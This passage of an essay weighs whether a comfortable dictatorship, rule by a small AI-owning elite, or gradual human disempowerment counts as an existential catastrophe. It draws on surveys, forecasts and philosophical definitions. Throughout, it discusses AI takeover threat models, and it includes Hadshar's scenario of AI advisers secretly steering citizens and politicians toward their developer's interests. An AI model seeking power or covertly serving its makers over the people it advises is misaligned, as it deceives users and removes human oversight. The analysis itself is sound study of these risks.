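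Davidson starts by comparing the average human with the average AI. Evolution rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty whenever these helped them survive and reproduce, and everyday life still often rewards both. Developers can watch an AI system throughout its training and try to reward it only for behaving well. He found the models of early 2025 kinder, more patient and more honest than people.

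The people or AIs that seize power would not be typical of their groups, so to judge how bad they would be, we need to know how much each group varies as well as its average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human moral character follows a bell curve with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, where higher scores are better. For AI, the mean is 60 and the standard deviation is 30, because we know so little about what values it will end up with. If only those who score below 20 seize power, the humans among them score 16 on average and the AIs score 6. In this example, the AIs that seize power are worse than the humans who do, even though the average AI is better than the average human.

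Davidson drew a graph along these lines and then gave reasons to doubt it. Whether someone seizes power depends less on how bad their goals are than on how willing they are to break rules and override other people. An AI that takes over has failed to learn to accept human control, but it may still have learned fairly good values. A human who takes over is likely to be unusually narcissistic, manipulative or callous. Davidson thought such a person was also more likely than an AI to want revenge or enjoy cruelty. He expected an AI to make fewer disastrous mistakes, though a human who followed AI advice could avoid these too.

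There are also reasons to think a human ruler might be better than an AI takeover. A takeover by AI would suggest that its training had gone badly wrong, perhaps so badly that it pursued goals of no value to us. Davidson expected later models to learn mainly from automated tasks such as coding, which reward getting things done rather than kindness. Many cruel people are cruel because it helps them get ahead, so a human ruler might behave better with no rivals left.

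If Davidson is right, anyone who counts an AI takeover as an existential catastrophe because of what the AI would do with the future should count a human takeover too. Someone who counted only the AI takeover would have to care about the ruler's species for its own sake. However, Davidson was comparing takeovers in general, and a ruler who keeps eight billion strangers in comfort is unlikely to be a sadist. The worst human outcomes are therefore much less likely in this case than in human takeovers generally.

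### Whether secure power would improve the ruler

In 2026, two writers debated online how risky it would be if powerful AI obeyed one person or a few. The more optimistic one argued that most people wish others more good than harm, and that rulers have usually been cruel because they were greedy, afraid or badly informed. Russian nobles exploited their serfs for income. Leopold II of Belgium wanted rubber from the Congo. A Soviet party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production in his region, then had so many animals slaughtered that later output suffered badly. The optimist thought a ruler with loyal superintelligent AI would need nobody's labour, fear no rival and have an honest adviser. Over decades or centuries, such a ruler would hear criticism, consider it from a position of safety and become a better person.

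The optimist put the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90% to 99%, and the chance of a truly horrible one, in which somebody like a sadist or psychopath gains control, at 1% to 10%. These odds are personal judgments, since nobody has ever held such power, and the optimist admitted to great uncertainty. "Good" is broad here and includes a future that stays locked into traditional values with everyone happy. The optimist favoured a single ruler only because giving many people AI that could invent new weapons seemed more dangerous. Both writers would have preferred that nobody build obedient superintelligent AI.

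The pessimist drew the opposite lesson from Leopold, who was good to the Belgians but horrible to the Congolese, because nobody could hold him to account in the Congo. A ruler with no use for people's labour might treat them as the early United States treated Native Americans, whose labour it did not need. A ruler with plenty to spare might prefer new creatures of their own design to existing people, and a well-meaning one might force a religion or ideology on everybody. The AI's honesty would not protect people, because rulers like agreement and would choose an AI that agreed with them. If several rulers competed, the pessimist expected those who cared least about ordinary people to win.

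In the comfortable case, the ruler is assumed not to mistreat anyone, so the remaining dispute is whether the ruler would grow wiser. Readers of the debate objected strongly to the idea that this would happen. One objection was that comfort makes people complacent. People often rethink their lives because something has gone wrong, and a ruler who can have any pleasure on request may never feel the need. A three-year-old ruler who got whatever they asked for, and matured only if they asked to, would probably not become a wise adult, and it is unclear why a grown-up with unlimited power should do much better.

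The optimist was relying on time. On any given day the ruler may be unlikely to ask the AI for help in becoming wiser, but over centuries the request should come. The reader who raised the complacency objection replied that a different request might come first, such as a change to the ruler's own mind that ends all interest in the matter. Let $a$ be the daily chance of a request that starts moral growth, and $b$ the daily chance of one that rules it out for good. The chance that growth comes first is

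$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

If $b$ is three times $a$, the chance is 25%, no matter how many thousands of years the ruler lives.

The AI's framing would also influence the ruler's values. It might point out contradictions between what the ruler says on different days and gradually lead them to a consistent concern for everyone's welfare, which is roughly the view the optimist expected most people to reach. It could just as well tell them, perhaps correctly, that they would be happier as a Confucian, a Christian or a Scientologist. The values that govern the future would therefore depend partly on whoever trained the AI.

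The optimist answered that the ruler's values need not change. Anyone who cares even slightly more about helping people than about hurting them could just tell the AI to make everyone's life better. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that people would be comfortable, but a much weaker defence of the ruler's other decisions.

Today's billionaires offer a little evidence of how much a ruler might give away. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they own about \$16 trillion, which would earn about \$800 billion a year at a real return of 5%, and they give away about \$50 billion a year, or about 6% of that return. If a ruler gave 6% of a galaxy to eight billion people, they would all be extremely rich, and the other 94% would go to whatever the ruler wanted.

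### What a pleasant future can miss

How much it matters what happens to the 94% depends on how good the future could have been. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, split the value of the future into two factors:

$$\text{expected value} = S \times F$$

$S$ is the chance that we survive this century, and $F$ is the expected value of the future if we do, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future. Surviving here means avoiding a near-total loss of value, which a note in MacAskill's collected series *Better Futures* (2025) equates with avoiding an existential catastrophe.

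His illustrative figures, which are close to his actual views, are 80% for $S$ and 10% for $F$. The future is then worth 8% of the best feasible one. Making survival certain would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Keeping the chance of survival at 80% but making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, 36 times as much. Raising $F$ from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain.

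$F$ can be this low even if most of the futures it averages over are pleasant. In the medieval legend of Cockaigne, people stay young and have all the food and sex they want. MacAskill suggested that medieval peasants would probably take today's rich countries for Cockaigne, though these are very far from perfect. What we would call a utopia may fall just as far short of what is possible. On the total view, the best feasible future might fill many galaxies with happy people. If the ruler keeps those galaxies as a private collection, nearly all of that value will be missing, however comfortable the eight billion people on Earth are.

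In this model, a comfortable dictatorship could count as either survival or a failure to survive. If its future is worth almost nothing compared with the best feasible one, humanity has failed to "survive", even though eight billion people are alive and well. Otherwise, humanity has survived but is doing badly on $F$. The number of people in charge matters only if it affects the value of what they choose.

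Greaves's test measures how much of the value we could expect is lost, which is different from how much of the possible value is lost. Suppose that our prospects are worth 8% of the best feasible future, as on MacAskill's figures, and that the takeover ends all risk of extinction. The takeover is then an existential catastrophe at her 50% threshold if the future under the ruler is worth less than 4% of the best feasible one, and at her 90% threshold if it is worth less than 0.8%. If it is worth 5%, the takeover is not an existential catastrophe at either threshold, though 95% of the possible value is lost. If it is worth more than 8%, the takeover improves on our prospects.

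### How many people have to decide

In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse considered an argument that even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating a mostly-great future, which they defined as one worth at least half as much as the best feasible future. The argument is that perhaps anyone who reflects for long enough, with superintelligent advice, will discover what is truly valuable and want to bring it about. MacAskill and Moorhouse were surprised by how many readers of their drafts believed this.

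A ruler may not reach the same moral conclusions as other people. People with different values agree on a good deal today because health and wealth help with almost any goal, but once everyone has plenty of both, they will have to choose what to do with them and may disagree. Politicians pick advisers who broadly share their outlook, and a ruler may likewise want AI that helps carry out the ruler's beliefs and never questions them. Without an objective moral truth, nothing would lead different people to the same conclusions, and even if there is one, it may be so alien that a ruler who learned it would not want to act on it.

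MacAskill and Moorhouse had more hope for trade. Suppose most people want a comfortable life in our galaxy, while a minority want to create as much happiness as possible. The majority can take the Milky Way and the minority can take every other galaxy within reach, and both get nearly everything they want. This deal requires both groups to have some power from the start, and a single ruler has nobody to bargain with. After weighing the chances of agreement and trade, MacAskill put $F$ between 5% and 10%.

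He also expected dictators to reflect less than free societies do, because moral progress often depends on open debate and a dictator never has to hear an opposing view. One can reply that very persuasive AI might ruin public debate in a free society too, and that a wise ruler could set up something better, though the second reply assumes the ruler is already wise.

A simple model of trade shows how much could depend on the number of people in power. Suppose that most people care only about what happens fairly close to home. One person in 10,000 would put the distant galaxies to the best possible use, and another one in 10,000 wants them for something worthless, such as shrines to themselves. People of these two kinds share out the distant galaxies equally among themselves, and nearly all the value of the future depends on how much goes to good use. If the $N$ people in power are a random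 sample of humanity, the expected value of the future, as a fraction of the best feasible one, is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-0.9998^{N}\right)$$

The term in brackets is the chance that at least one person of either kind is in power. The formula includes one half because good and worthless uses are equally likely to prevail. The table compares each number of rulers with a world where everyone has some power.

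| People in power | Expected value of the future | Loss compared with everyone having power | Existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold? | At the 90% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 99.98% | yes | yes |
| 100 | 1% | 98% | yes | yes |
| 1,000 | 9% | 82% | yes | no |
| 10,000 | 43% | 14% | no | no |
| 1 million | 50% | almost none | no | no |

The figure of one in 10,000 is only a guess. People who seize power together would also be much more alike than a random sample, so 10,000 of them might do no better than 100 people chosen at random. The more people have power, the more likely it is that one of them would destroy everything on purpose.

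Still, the model lets us separate the two grounds for calling the takeover a catastrophe. Ten thousand rulers from all walks of life would exclude all but one in every 800,000 people, but the future would lose only about 14% of its expected value, which is far too little to count as an existential catastrophe at either threshold. If this takeover is still an existential catastrophe, the reason can't be that the rulers are likely to choose badly.

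### Whether exclusion is itself the loss

Suppose a single ruler chooses perfectly and the best feasible future follows. On the total view, the takeover is an enormous improvement. Anyone who still calls it an existential catastrophe must think that something of great value is lost when one person decides for everybody. MacAskill set this issue aside, explaining in a note in *Better Futures* that the series does not discuss whether a great future has to come about through a just or legitimate process.

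Most of the usual arguments for giving people a say assume that a ruler is likely to choose badly, so they do not apply to a perfect ruler. MacAskill wants society to aim for what he calls viatopia, a state from which it can guide itself towards a near-best future. In a viatopia, existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish, many futures remain open and people make major decisions thoughtfully. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) also presents preventing autocracy as a way to keep humanity's options open. These are good reasons to share power while nobody knows what the best future is. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* ranks the concentration of power through AI among the most pressing issues in the world, and one could agree either because a ruler is likely to choose badly or because people should have a say even under a perfect ruler.

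No one person seems to lose much. A single voter among eight billion has almost no influence on the world's future, and the optimist in the 2026 debate remarked that even in a democracy people have little say and do not feel that they have much. The loss of a say alone would reach Greaves's 50% threshold only if it made a comfortable life worth less than half as much. Billions of people already live under governments they cannot vote out, and probably few of them would put the loss that high.

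The loss is much easier to see for the population as a whole than for any one person. No single voter can remove a government, but voters together can, and a permanent ruler takes that power away. This argument treats humanity as a group with interests of its own. Finneron-Burns warned that what is good for humanity might be bad for individuals. This case is the reverse, because each person does well while humanity loses control of its future. Maheshwari doubted that humanity as a whole has any procedure for making decisions, and the world has never governed itself as one body. On that view, the ruler takes away no existing self-government but permanently ends humanity's chance of achieving it, which is a literal loss of potential.

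The definitions differ in which of these losses they can register.

| Definition | If the ruler is likely to choose badly | If the ruler chooses well but excludes everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: drastic loss of potential for desirable development | catastrophe if the loss is drastic | only if "desirable" includes self-government |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord, Greaves: loss of most expected value | catastrophe if the loss is large enough | only if having a say makes up most of the value |
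| Ord: destruction of humanity's long-term potential | catastrophe if only bad futures remain | arguably, if potential requires everyone's participation |
| Sienicki and Sienicki: permanent disempowerment | catastrophe on the majority reading, whatever the ruler chooses | catastrophe on the majority reading |
| Finneron-Burns: the end of human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing | only if people stop flourishing | only if flourishing requires a say |

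Bostrom's 2013 grid of risks would probably not count this case as existential, because it requires a "crushing" loss and the ruler's subjects live better than we do. Ord's phrase about "the combined actions of each and every human" applies more strongly here than after a massacre, because the eight billion are still alive and could have helped to decide what humanity does. But they can still write music, do science and raise children together, so much of what Ord had in mind may survive. Sienicki and Sienicki come closest to treating exclusion as the catastrophe, though on the inclusive reading humanity has kept its influence because the ruler is human.

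Even if all eight billion people voted for the ruler, having seen how well things were going, their descendants would have had no vote, and over a billion years those descendants would be nearly everyone who lived under the regime. This weakens the argument some people would make, that exclusion is no loss if everyone agrees to it. Forethought quotes Thomas Jefferson, who wrote to James Madison that "the earth belongs always to the living generation" and thought that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years. On that principle, even a unanimous vote could not make the arrangement permanent.

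The ruler could get round this by ensuring that each new generation approves. The optimist conceded that a ruler who wanted admiration could have the AI make everyone feel it, but thought this need not be very harmful in itself. Someone who values self-government would consider it worse than taking away the vote, because people would lose the wish to decide for themselves as well as the power to do so. But that person then has to call it an existential catastrophe when billions of people live happily, admire their ruler and would turn down a vote.

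## Most people gradually lose influence while a few keep theirs

Suppose nobody seizes power. Companies replace their staff with AI because it does the work better and more cheaply, and governments do the same with clerks, soldiers and tax inspectors. After some decades, most people live on payments from the state, which gets nearly all its money from AI companies. They still vote, but the results change little. Perhaps only the ten thousand people who own or run the AI companies still influence the world's future.

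On the majority reading, this is a catastrophe if "humanity" refers to the people who decide, as it was under the comfortable dictatorship. On the inclusive reading, humanity keeps its influence as long as the ten thousand keep theirs. A slow loss is harder to judge than a coup because it may be unclear whether the owners are really in charge, and the catastrophe doesn't happen on a particular day.

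### Why institutions need people

Economies, governments and cultures give people much of what they want partly because people can vote, strike and choose what to buy. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) suggested that it might matter even more that these systems cannot run without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen such a system run without them.

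In the United States, by their figures, workers had received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending made up about 70% of it. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and because the customer has earned wages too. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Governments funded by oil need their citizens less and tend to answer to them less. Culture also depends on people's attention. An idea can't spread unless people adopt it, and one that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them.

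AI could weaken all these ties without any person or AI system planning it. A firm that waits for human approval loses business to one that doesn't. People stop training for jobs that AI will soon do, which gives employers even less reason to hire them. Taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages, and automated police carry out whatever orders they receive. AI systems write, recommend and respond to each other's material, so an ideology could keep spreading no matter how much it harmed people. In a simple illustrative model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do every job, so workers might get little warning.

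People could lose influence while getting richer, which Kulveit and colleagues called relative disempowerment. As an invented example, if people's income grew by 3% a year and the whole economy by 10%, after fifty years people would be more than four times as rich, but their share of the economy would be about 4% of what it was. Kulveit and colleagues compared this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is in some ways livelier than ever but who have little influence over the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs even as the economy booms.

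### Whether the owners lose control too

Kulveit and colleagues called the end state an existential catastrophe for two reasons. Humanity could no longer direct resources towards goals it had chosen, which they considered an enormous loss of potential in Ord's sense even if living standards never fell. They also thought that people without any power might eventually be unable to feed or protect themselves, which could lead to extinction.

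The first reason depends on who counts as "humanity". In a footnote, Kulveit and colleagues warned of the disempowerment of "humanity at large", which could mean the general public or the whole species, including elites. They did not say explicitly which they meant, or whether a few people could escape disempowerment. The second reason applies to everyone who cannot pay for food, which presumably excludes the owners.

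Some of their remarks suggest that the elites would lose control too. They noted that debate often focuses on AI concentrating power in a small group, but said that much power might instead pass to AI systems at humans' expense. They imagined states in which important decisions are out of the hands of "citizens and even politicians". They cited an essay by Beren Millidge, who pointed out that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution, despite starting with most of the advantages.

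Their argument about competition leads to the same conclusion. If decision-makers who resist handing decisions over to AI lose out to those who don't, this should apply to billionaires too. An owner who insists on reading every contract will lose business to one who lets the AI sign. Eventually, only the owners who interfere least are left. They have enormous fortunes but decide very little, so neither the broad population nor any small group of humans is in control. On both readings, humanity has then lost its influence.

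But the argument is weaker when companies face less competition. A company with no rivals is freer to overrule its AI, so the fewer owners there are, the more likely some human is still in charge. A monopoly might therefore prevent humanity's disempowerment on the inclusive reading, but on the majority reading it would be one of the ways disempowerment happens. A regulator deciding whether to break up the last big AI company would have to know which reading to use.

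80,000 Hours treats gradual disempowerment and extreme power concentration as separate but overlapping problems. Gradual disempowerment can go as far as all humans losing power, whereas some humans always keep it under extreme power concentration. The same economic forces could produce either. The organisation acknowledges that a developer with a monopoly would feel less pressure to neglect safety, but thinks there are other ways to manage that risk.

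### Oligarchs behind generous payments

In a scenario Hadshar describes in an interview with 80,000 Hours, oligarchs use generous handouts to mask their power and never have to cancel an election. Small groups inside the parties choose the candidates, and they increasingly delegate this choice to biased AI systems run by the big technology companies. As a result, the candidates who reach the ballot approve of those companies.

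In her written profile for 80,000 Hours, she tells a similar story about an invented company, Apex AI, whose systems learn to do AI research in 2029. By 2032, AI companies pay most federal taxes. The president proposes blocking a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the computing power behind American AI. Economic models running on Apex's systems predict that blocking it would wreck the economy and let China overtake the United States, and the proposal is quietly dropped. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers hear that the merger is in the national interest. By 2035, the American economy has tripled in size, and Apex and its partner have no need to openly take over the council that directs the country's AI, though they could.

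This is less innocent than the drift Kulveit and colleagues described, because the AI systems are secretly working for Apex. It also leaves somebody in charge, so the verdict under the inclusive reading again depends on what the executives do with the future. Hadshar thought that a few people with similar backgrounds might become tyrants. Even if they were generous, she expected the future to be much less good than one with proper representation.

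Unlike the subjects of a permanent dictator, Hadshar's voters could in principle elect somebody else. If they have a real chance of doing so, their loss of influence is not permanent and no existential catastrophe has happened yet. If they never will, because everything they read comes from the companies they would be voting against, their vote makes no difference to what the future is likely to hold. Greaves refused to credit humanity with potential merely because a dictator could resign, and much the same reasoning applies to voters who could elect somebody else but never will.

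### What "~all" humans allows

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gave a probability to each of the six premises in his argument, assuming the earlier ones are true. The fifth premise is that AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended will permanently disempower "~all of humanity". The sixth is that this would be an existential catastrophe, which he thought 95% likely. The six probabilities multiply to about a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070. He raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

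The "~" in "~all" means "approximately", so a few people can keep their power without making the premise false. "~all" is a fair description if ten thousand people keep theirs, since 99.9999% have then lost it, but not if 800 million do. Humanity can therefore lose its power even though some humans have not, which fits the majority reading. Carlsmith compared our position to that of chimpanzees, who have no power over humans even though no single human rules the world. If a few chimpanzees did gain some influence over humans, chimpanzees as a group would still have almost none.

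However, Carlsmith wrote that what matters is "whether *humans* have been left out", and in a footnote he set aside scenarios in which AI empowers "human actors in the wrong ways". Ten thousand owners with obedient AI therefore fit his phrase but fall outside his argument. His 95% doesn't carry over to them either. He defined an existential catastrophe by how much value the future loses, and he allowed for the other 5% because AI systems might create a good future themselves. His estimate doesn't measure how likely ten thousand humans are to create one.

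Carlsmith also specified that the disempowerment is "unintentional". He thought sharing power with AI might ultimately be right, especially if the AI systems are conscious and cooperative, but he wanted it to be a path "we *chose*, on purpose, with full knowledge". Again, it is unclear who "we" includes. If ten thousand owners knowingly hand the world's decisions to AI, the other eight billion people have not chosen this. But if everyone has to agree, hardly any transfer of power could count as intentional.

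Gradual disempowerment is hard to classify under this condition. Each firm that replaces its accountants with AI knows what it is doing, but nobody chooses the overall result with full knowledge, so it seems fairest to call that result unintentional. Gradual disempowerment still doesn't fit Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises, which require AI systems that seek power.

### Whose agency gets a score

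Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency as a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means people have no meaningful influence and 1 means they have strong influence. People have meaningful agency if they can in practice shape important objectives, challenge decisions and change the rules that govern AI, even if they don't supervise everything it does. Sienicki and Sienicki say that this scale is not calibrated and that it leaves open how influence is distributed among people.

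Anyone using the score would have to choose how to combine many people's influence into one number, because there are several ways to do it. Suppose 1,000 people each have their own score, and one keeps full influence while the other 999 have none. The table compares this with a world where everyone has full influence and a world where AI decides everything.

| Measure | Everyone has influence | One person has influence | AI decides everything |
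|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Median score | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest score | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Does any human still steer? | yes | yes | no |

The median score follows the majority reading and is the same in the world with one influential person as under rule by AI. The highest score follows the inclusive reading, so it doesn't distinguish that world from one where everyone has a say. A test of whether any human still has influence would show no loss, although 999 people have lost all their influence. The average score is close to the median. With ten thousand influential people out of eight billion, it would be about one in a million.

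Even the average works only if each score measures a person's influence on a fixed scale. If it instead measures their share of total control, the average among 1,000 people is 0.001 whether they share control equally or one person has all of it. This average would fall if power passed to AI, but would stay the same if power passed from many people to a few.

The measures also differ on when influence is lost. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 people lose their influence each year. The average falls by 0.01 a year for a century. The median stays at 1 for nearly fifty years and then drops to 0. The highest score stays at 1 until year 100, when the last ten people lose their influence. It never falls if the process stops in year 99, while those ten still have theirs.

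(A low score is not yet a catastrophe for Sienicki and Sienicki, since the loss must also be permanent.)

Greaves's test also makes the catastrophe hard to date, because it applies to events. Suppose that each year of automation removes 5% of the future's remaining expected value. No single year's loss comes near her 50% threshold, but more than half of the value is gone after 14 years and more than 90% after 45. The decline counts as an existential catastrophe only if we treat the whole process as a single event. If people could see the decline coming, most of the loss in expected value would come at the start, when it became likely that nobody would stop it.

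### Whether people would let it happen

People might stop this gradual loss of influence. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticised gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for treating the public as onlookers. He thought they included plenty of feedback that worsens the loss, such as companies using their wealth to gain political influence, but none that would slow it. In his view, people's beliefs about AI can matter as much as its actual effects, just as a rumour can bring down a sound bank. Workers who blame AI for losing their jobs may organise against it even if bad management was the real cause.

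Workers have resisted new technology before. The Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička noted that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may help them organise. He could imagine politics dividing between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their work or independence to it. He doubted that the result would be the same everywhere, since the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and China's government controls its economy more tightly.

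He called one possibility a "social singularity", in which the mere expectation of superhuman AI disrupts society so much that it changes how, or whether, people develop the technology.

These are good reasons to doubt a smooth decline, but they don't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička acknowledged that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. They faced employers who still needed workers, and the screenwriters had leverage because the studios still needed scripts. Kulveit and colleagues expected this kind of leverage to disappear, and they thought AI surveillance might let a government put down unrest before it spread. Resistance therefore has its best chance early, when people have lost least and may see little reason to resist. Jedlička conceded that some paths might still end in disempowerment, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order.

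His division into two blocs also changes the case, because the loyalists include ordinary employees of AI companies and their suppliers. If three billion of the world's eight billion people kept their influence, the median score would be 0, so the majority reading would still count this as a catastrophe, even though three billion people are not a small elite.

### Ownership, votes and AI representatives

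People who can no longer earn wages might keep their influence by owning shares in AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues accepted that ownership could keep people well off, but didn't think it would keep them in control. The aristocrats Millidge described lost power despite owning a great deal. Kulveit and colleagues also cited the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who worried that people might become too weak to defend their property rights. If shareholders voted to slow their company down for the sake of human beings, a rival would take its customers.

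These replies apply to large fortunes as well as small ones. If shares stop giving anyone control over AI, the ten thousand owners lose their influence along with everyone else. If shares still give control, spreading them widely might preserve most people's influence. The elite can stay in charge while everyone else is powerless only if large holdings alone give control, perhaps because a few big owners can coordinate more easily than billions of small ones.

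The state could instead tax AI profits and share out the money. Hadshar expected some redistribution but worried that poor countries would get little of it. Kulveit and colleagues saw a deeper problem. A government that pays everyone's income has power over them, and they lose the influence they had when it relied on their taxes.

Voters might still keep such a government in check. Retired and unemployed people vote today, and democracies pay attention to them even though they produce little. Hadshar agreed that values matter as well as economics, and she did not expect countries like the United States to take the vote away. But most of the world's people do not live in democracies, and she thought that AI-written material could quickly change people's beliefs in strange ways, including their beliefs about who deserves a vote.

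Norway is the encouraging example, because it has a lot of oil and remains a healthy democracy. One explanation is that it already had strong institutions when the oil money arrived, in which case other established democracies might cope with AI too. Another, offered by Hadshar, is that Norway depends less on oil. By her rough figures, oil provides about 30% of its revenue, compared with about 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. If that share is what matters, Norway's example offers little reassurance, since she expected practically all government revenue to come from AI eventually. There are too few countries to tell which explanation is right.

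Kulveit and colleagues added that laws written by AI might become too complicated for voters or politicians to follow. They were not sure that direct democracy would help, because it would leave the state more exposed to AI's influence on public opinion.

Their own suggestions include AI representatives that argue for each person's interests and can keep up with other AI systems. But people would probably have to get their representatives from the companies whose power they are trying to limit. 80,000 Hours warns that AI advisers may subtly favour the firms that built them, either by design or because nobody checked. Hadshar also expected rich people to have better systems and more computing power, so a billionaire's representative could outmanoeuvre everyone else's. Strong competition between AI companies might narrow this gap by giving ordinary customers very capable models.

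If everyone had a faithful representative of equal ability, the broad population would keep its influence, so there would be no disempowerment on either reading. Most people might still have little idea what their representatives had agreed to.

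## How surveys, forecasts and laws word the question

People who publish a probability of catastrophe or draft a law against one have to describe it first. The best-known wordings rarely mention an outcome that is good for a few people and bad for the rest. Most still imply whether that outcome counts as a catastrophe, but the implied answers differ.

### The survey of AI researchers

The most familiar figures for AI come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks how likely they think it is that progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". For the latest wave, in December 2024, it wrote to nearly 20,000 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues. About a tenth replied, and 1,580 responses were usable. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek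 lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. The median had been 5% in 2023. The answers are very spread out: a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more, according to the quartiles in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

AI Impacts randomly gives each researcher one of three versions of the question, which differ in the cause or the time limit. The table shows the 2023 results from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024).

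| Cause of the extinction or disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share who gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

In the latest wave, 1,489 people answered one of the three versions. Their mean was 18.2%, and 51% of them gave at least 10%.

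None of the versions specifies how respondents should treat an elite. The human species is not extinct if ten thousand people survive. If ten thousand people rule everyone else, the species has lost its power on the majority reading but not on the inclusive one. The words "similarly permanent and severe" also require respondents to judge whether the loss is as bad as extinction. Someone who takes the majority reading might still exclude a dictatorship in which people live comfortably, because that seems much better than extinction.

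AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods describes testing the questions by having people take the survey while saying aloud what they thought each question meant. This testing should have caught the worst misunderstandings, but it doesn't give later respondents a rule for whether a small elite counts as humanity. Many of them had probably never needed one. In 2023, respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median answer as everyone else, 5%.

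The answers to the two versions offer a small clue to how respondents read the question. If a dictator used obedient AI to disempower nearly everyone, "future AI advances" would be the cause, but human inability to control the AI would not. The first version therefore covers everything the second does and, on the majority reading, also covers rule by a few people. If many respondents had taken that reading and thought such rule fairly likely, the first version should have produced clearly higher answers, but it produced lower ones. Chance alone would seldom create a 3.2-point gap between the means of groups this large, and the medians had differed in the same way in 2022.

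Since a broader event can't be less likely than a narrower one it includes, the wording must have influenced people's answers. Perhaps mentioning a loss of control brings a vivid story to mind. This effect could easily hide a smaller one in the other direction, so we can't tell from the results how many respondents were thinking of dictators.

In another question in 2023, 1,345 researchers rated how much concern eleven scenarios for the next thirty years deserved. 73% said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same of AI worsening inequality by disproportionately benefiting certain individuals. In the latest wave, both figures were still around 70%, compared with less than half for a powerful AI with badly set goals. One of the eleven scenarios, near-full automation that "leaves most people economically powerless",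 is close to the majority reading. But respondents did not have to say how likely any scenario was or whether it would be permanent. As Grace and colleagues point out, a scenario can cause concern because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, so these ratings can't supply what the other question leaves out.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an experiment that put the same question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, while the human researchers' answers ran from 0% to 100%. The question contained the same undefined phrase, so the closer agreement among the models' answers doesn't settle what the 10% is a probability of.

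### Five thousand survivors

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, used population figures to define extinction and catastrophe. Humanity counted as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained, and the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years counted as a catastrophe.

Under the tournament's rules, a pandemic that leaves 6,000 people alive is a catastrophe but not extinction, and the same goes for our ten thousand. If it leaves 4,000, it counts as extinction, even if the survivors are rich, healthy and about to have large families. A cut-off gives forecasters an event that somebody could in principle check, and a population that small might well die out. But 4,000 people would be at least four times Rodriguez's minimum viable population. Sienicki and Sienicki use a stricter definition, under which even a population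 that can no longer reproduce is not yet extinct.

The tournament included superforecasters, who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, and specialists in particular risks. The median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 1% chance of extinction. The specialists' medians were 20% and 6%.

The gap between 9% and 1% also includes the chance of disasters that kill one person in eight and leave seven billion alive, so it can't be read as the chance that only a few people survive. A forecaster could attribute the whole gap to such disasters and think it almost impossible for a catastrophe to leave only ten thousand survivors.

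For extinction caused by AI, Grace and colleagues list four medians from the tournament:

| Group | Median probability by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% |
| AI experts | 3% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% |

They describe the event as AI causing humanity to go extinct and omit the figure of 5,000, which makes the event sound slightly narrower than it was.

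Neither of the tournament's thresholds covers a takeover that leaves most people alive. A forecaster who was certain that a dictator would enslave the whole world by 2050, with few deaths, could honestly answer 0% to both questions. AI Impacts' survey also counts disempowerment, which may be one reason why the researchers in its latest wave gave 10% while the tournament's AI experts gave 3%. It can't be the only reason, because the survey's main version has no time limit and the two groups contained different people, who answered about two years apart.

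Small changes in how people are asked can also affect their answers more than any definition does. In a related study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the format of the question. Their estimates were much lower when they first saw the odds of some other unlikely events. Counting rule by a small elite as an existential catastrophe could shift a person's answer that far only if they thought such rule was vastly more likely than extinction.

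### What the laws count

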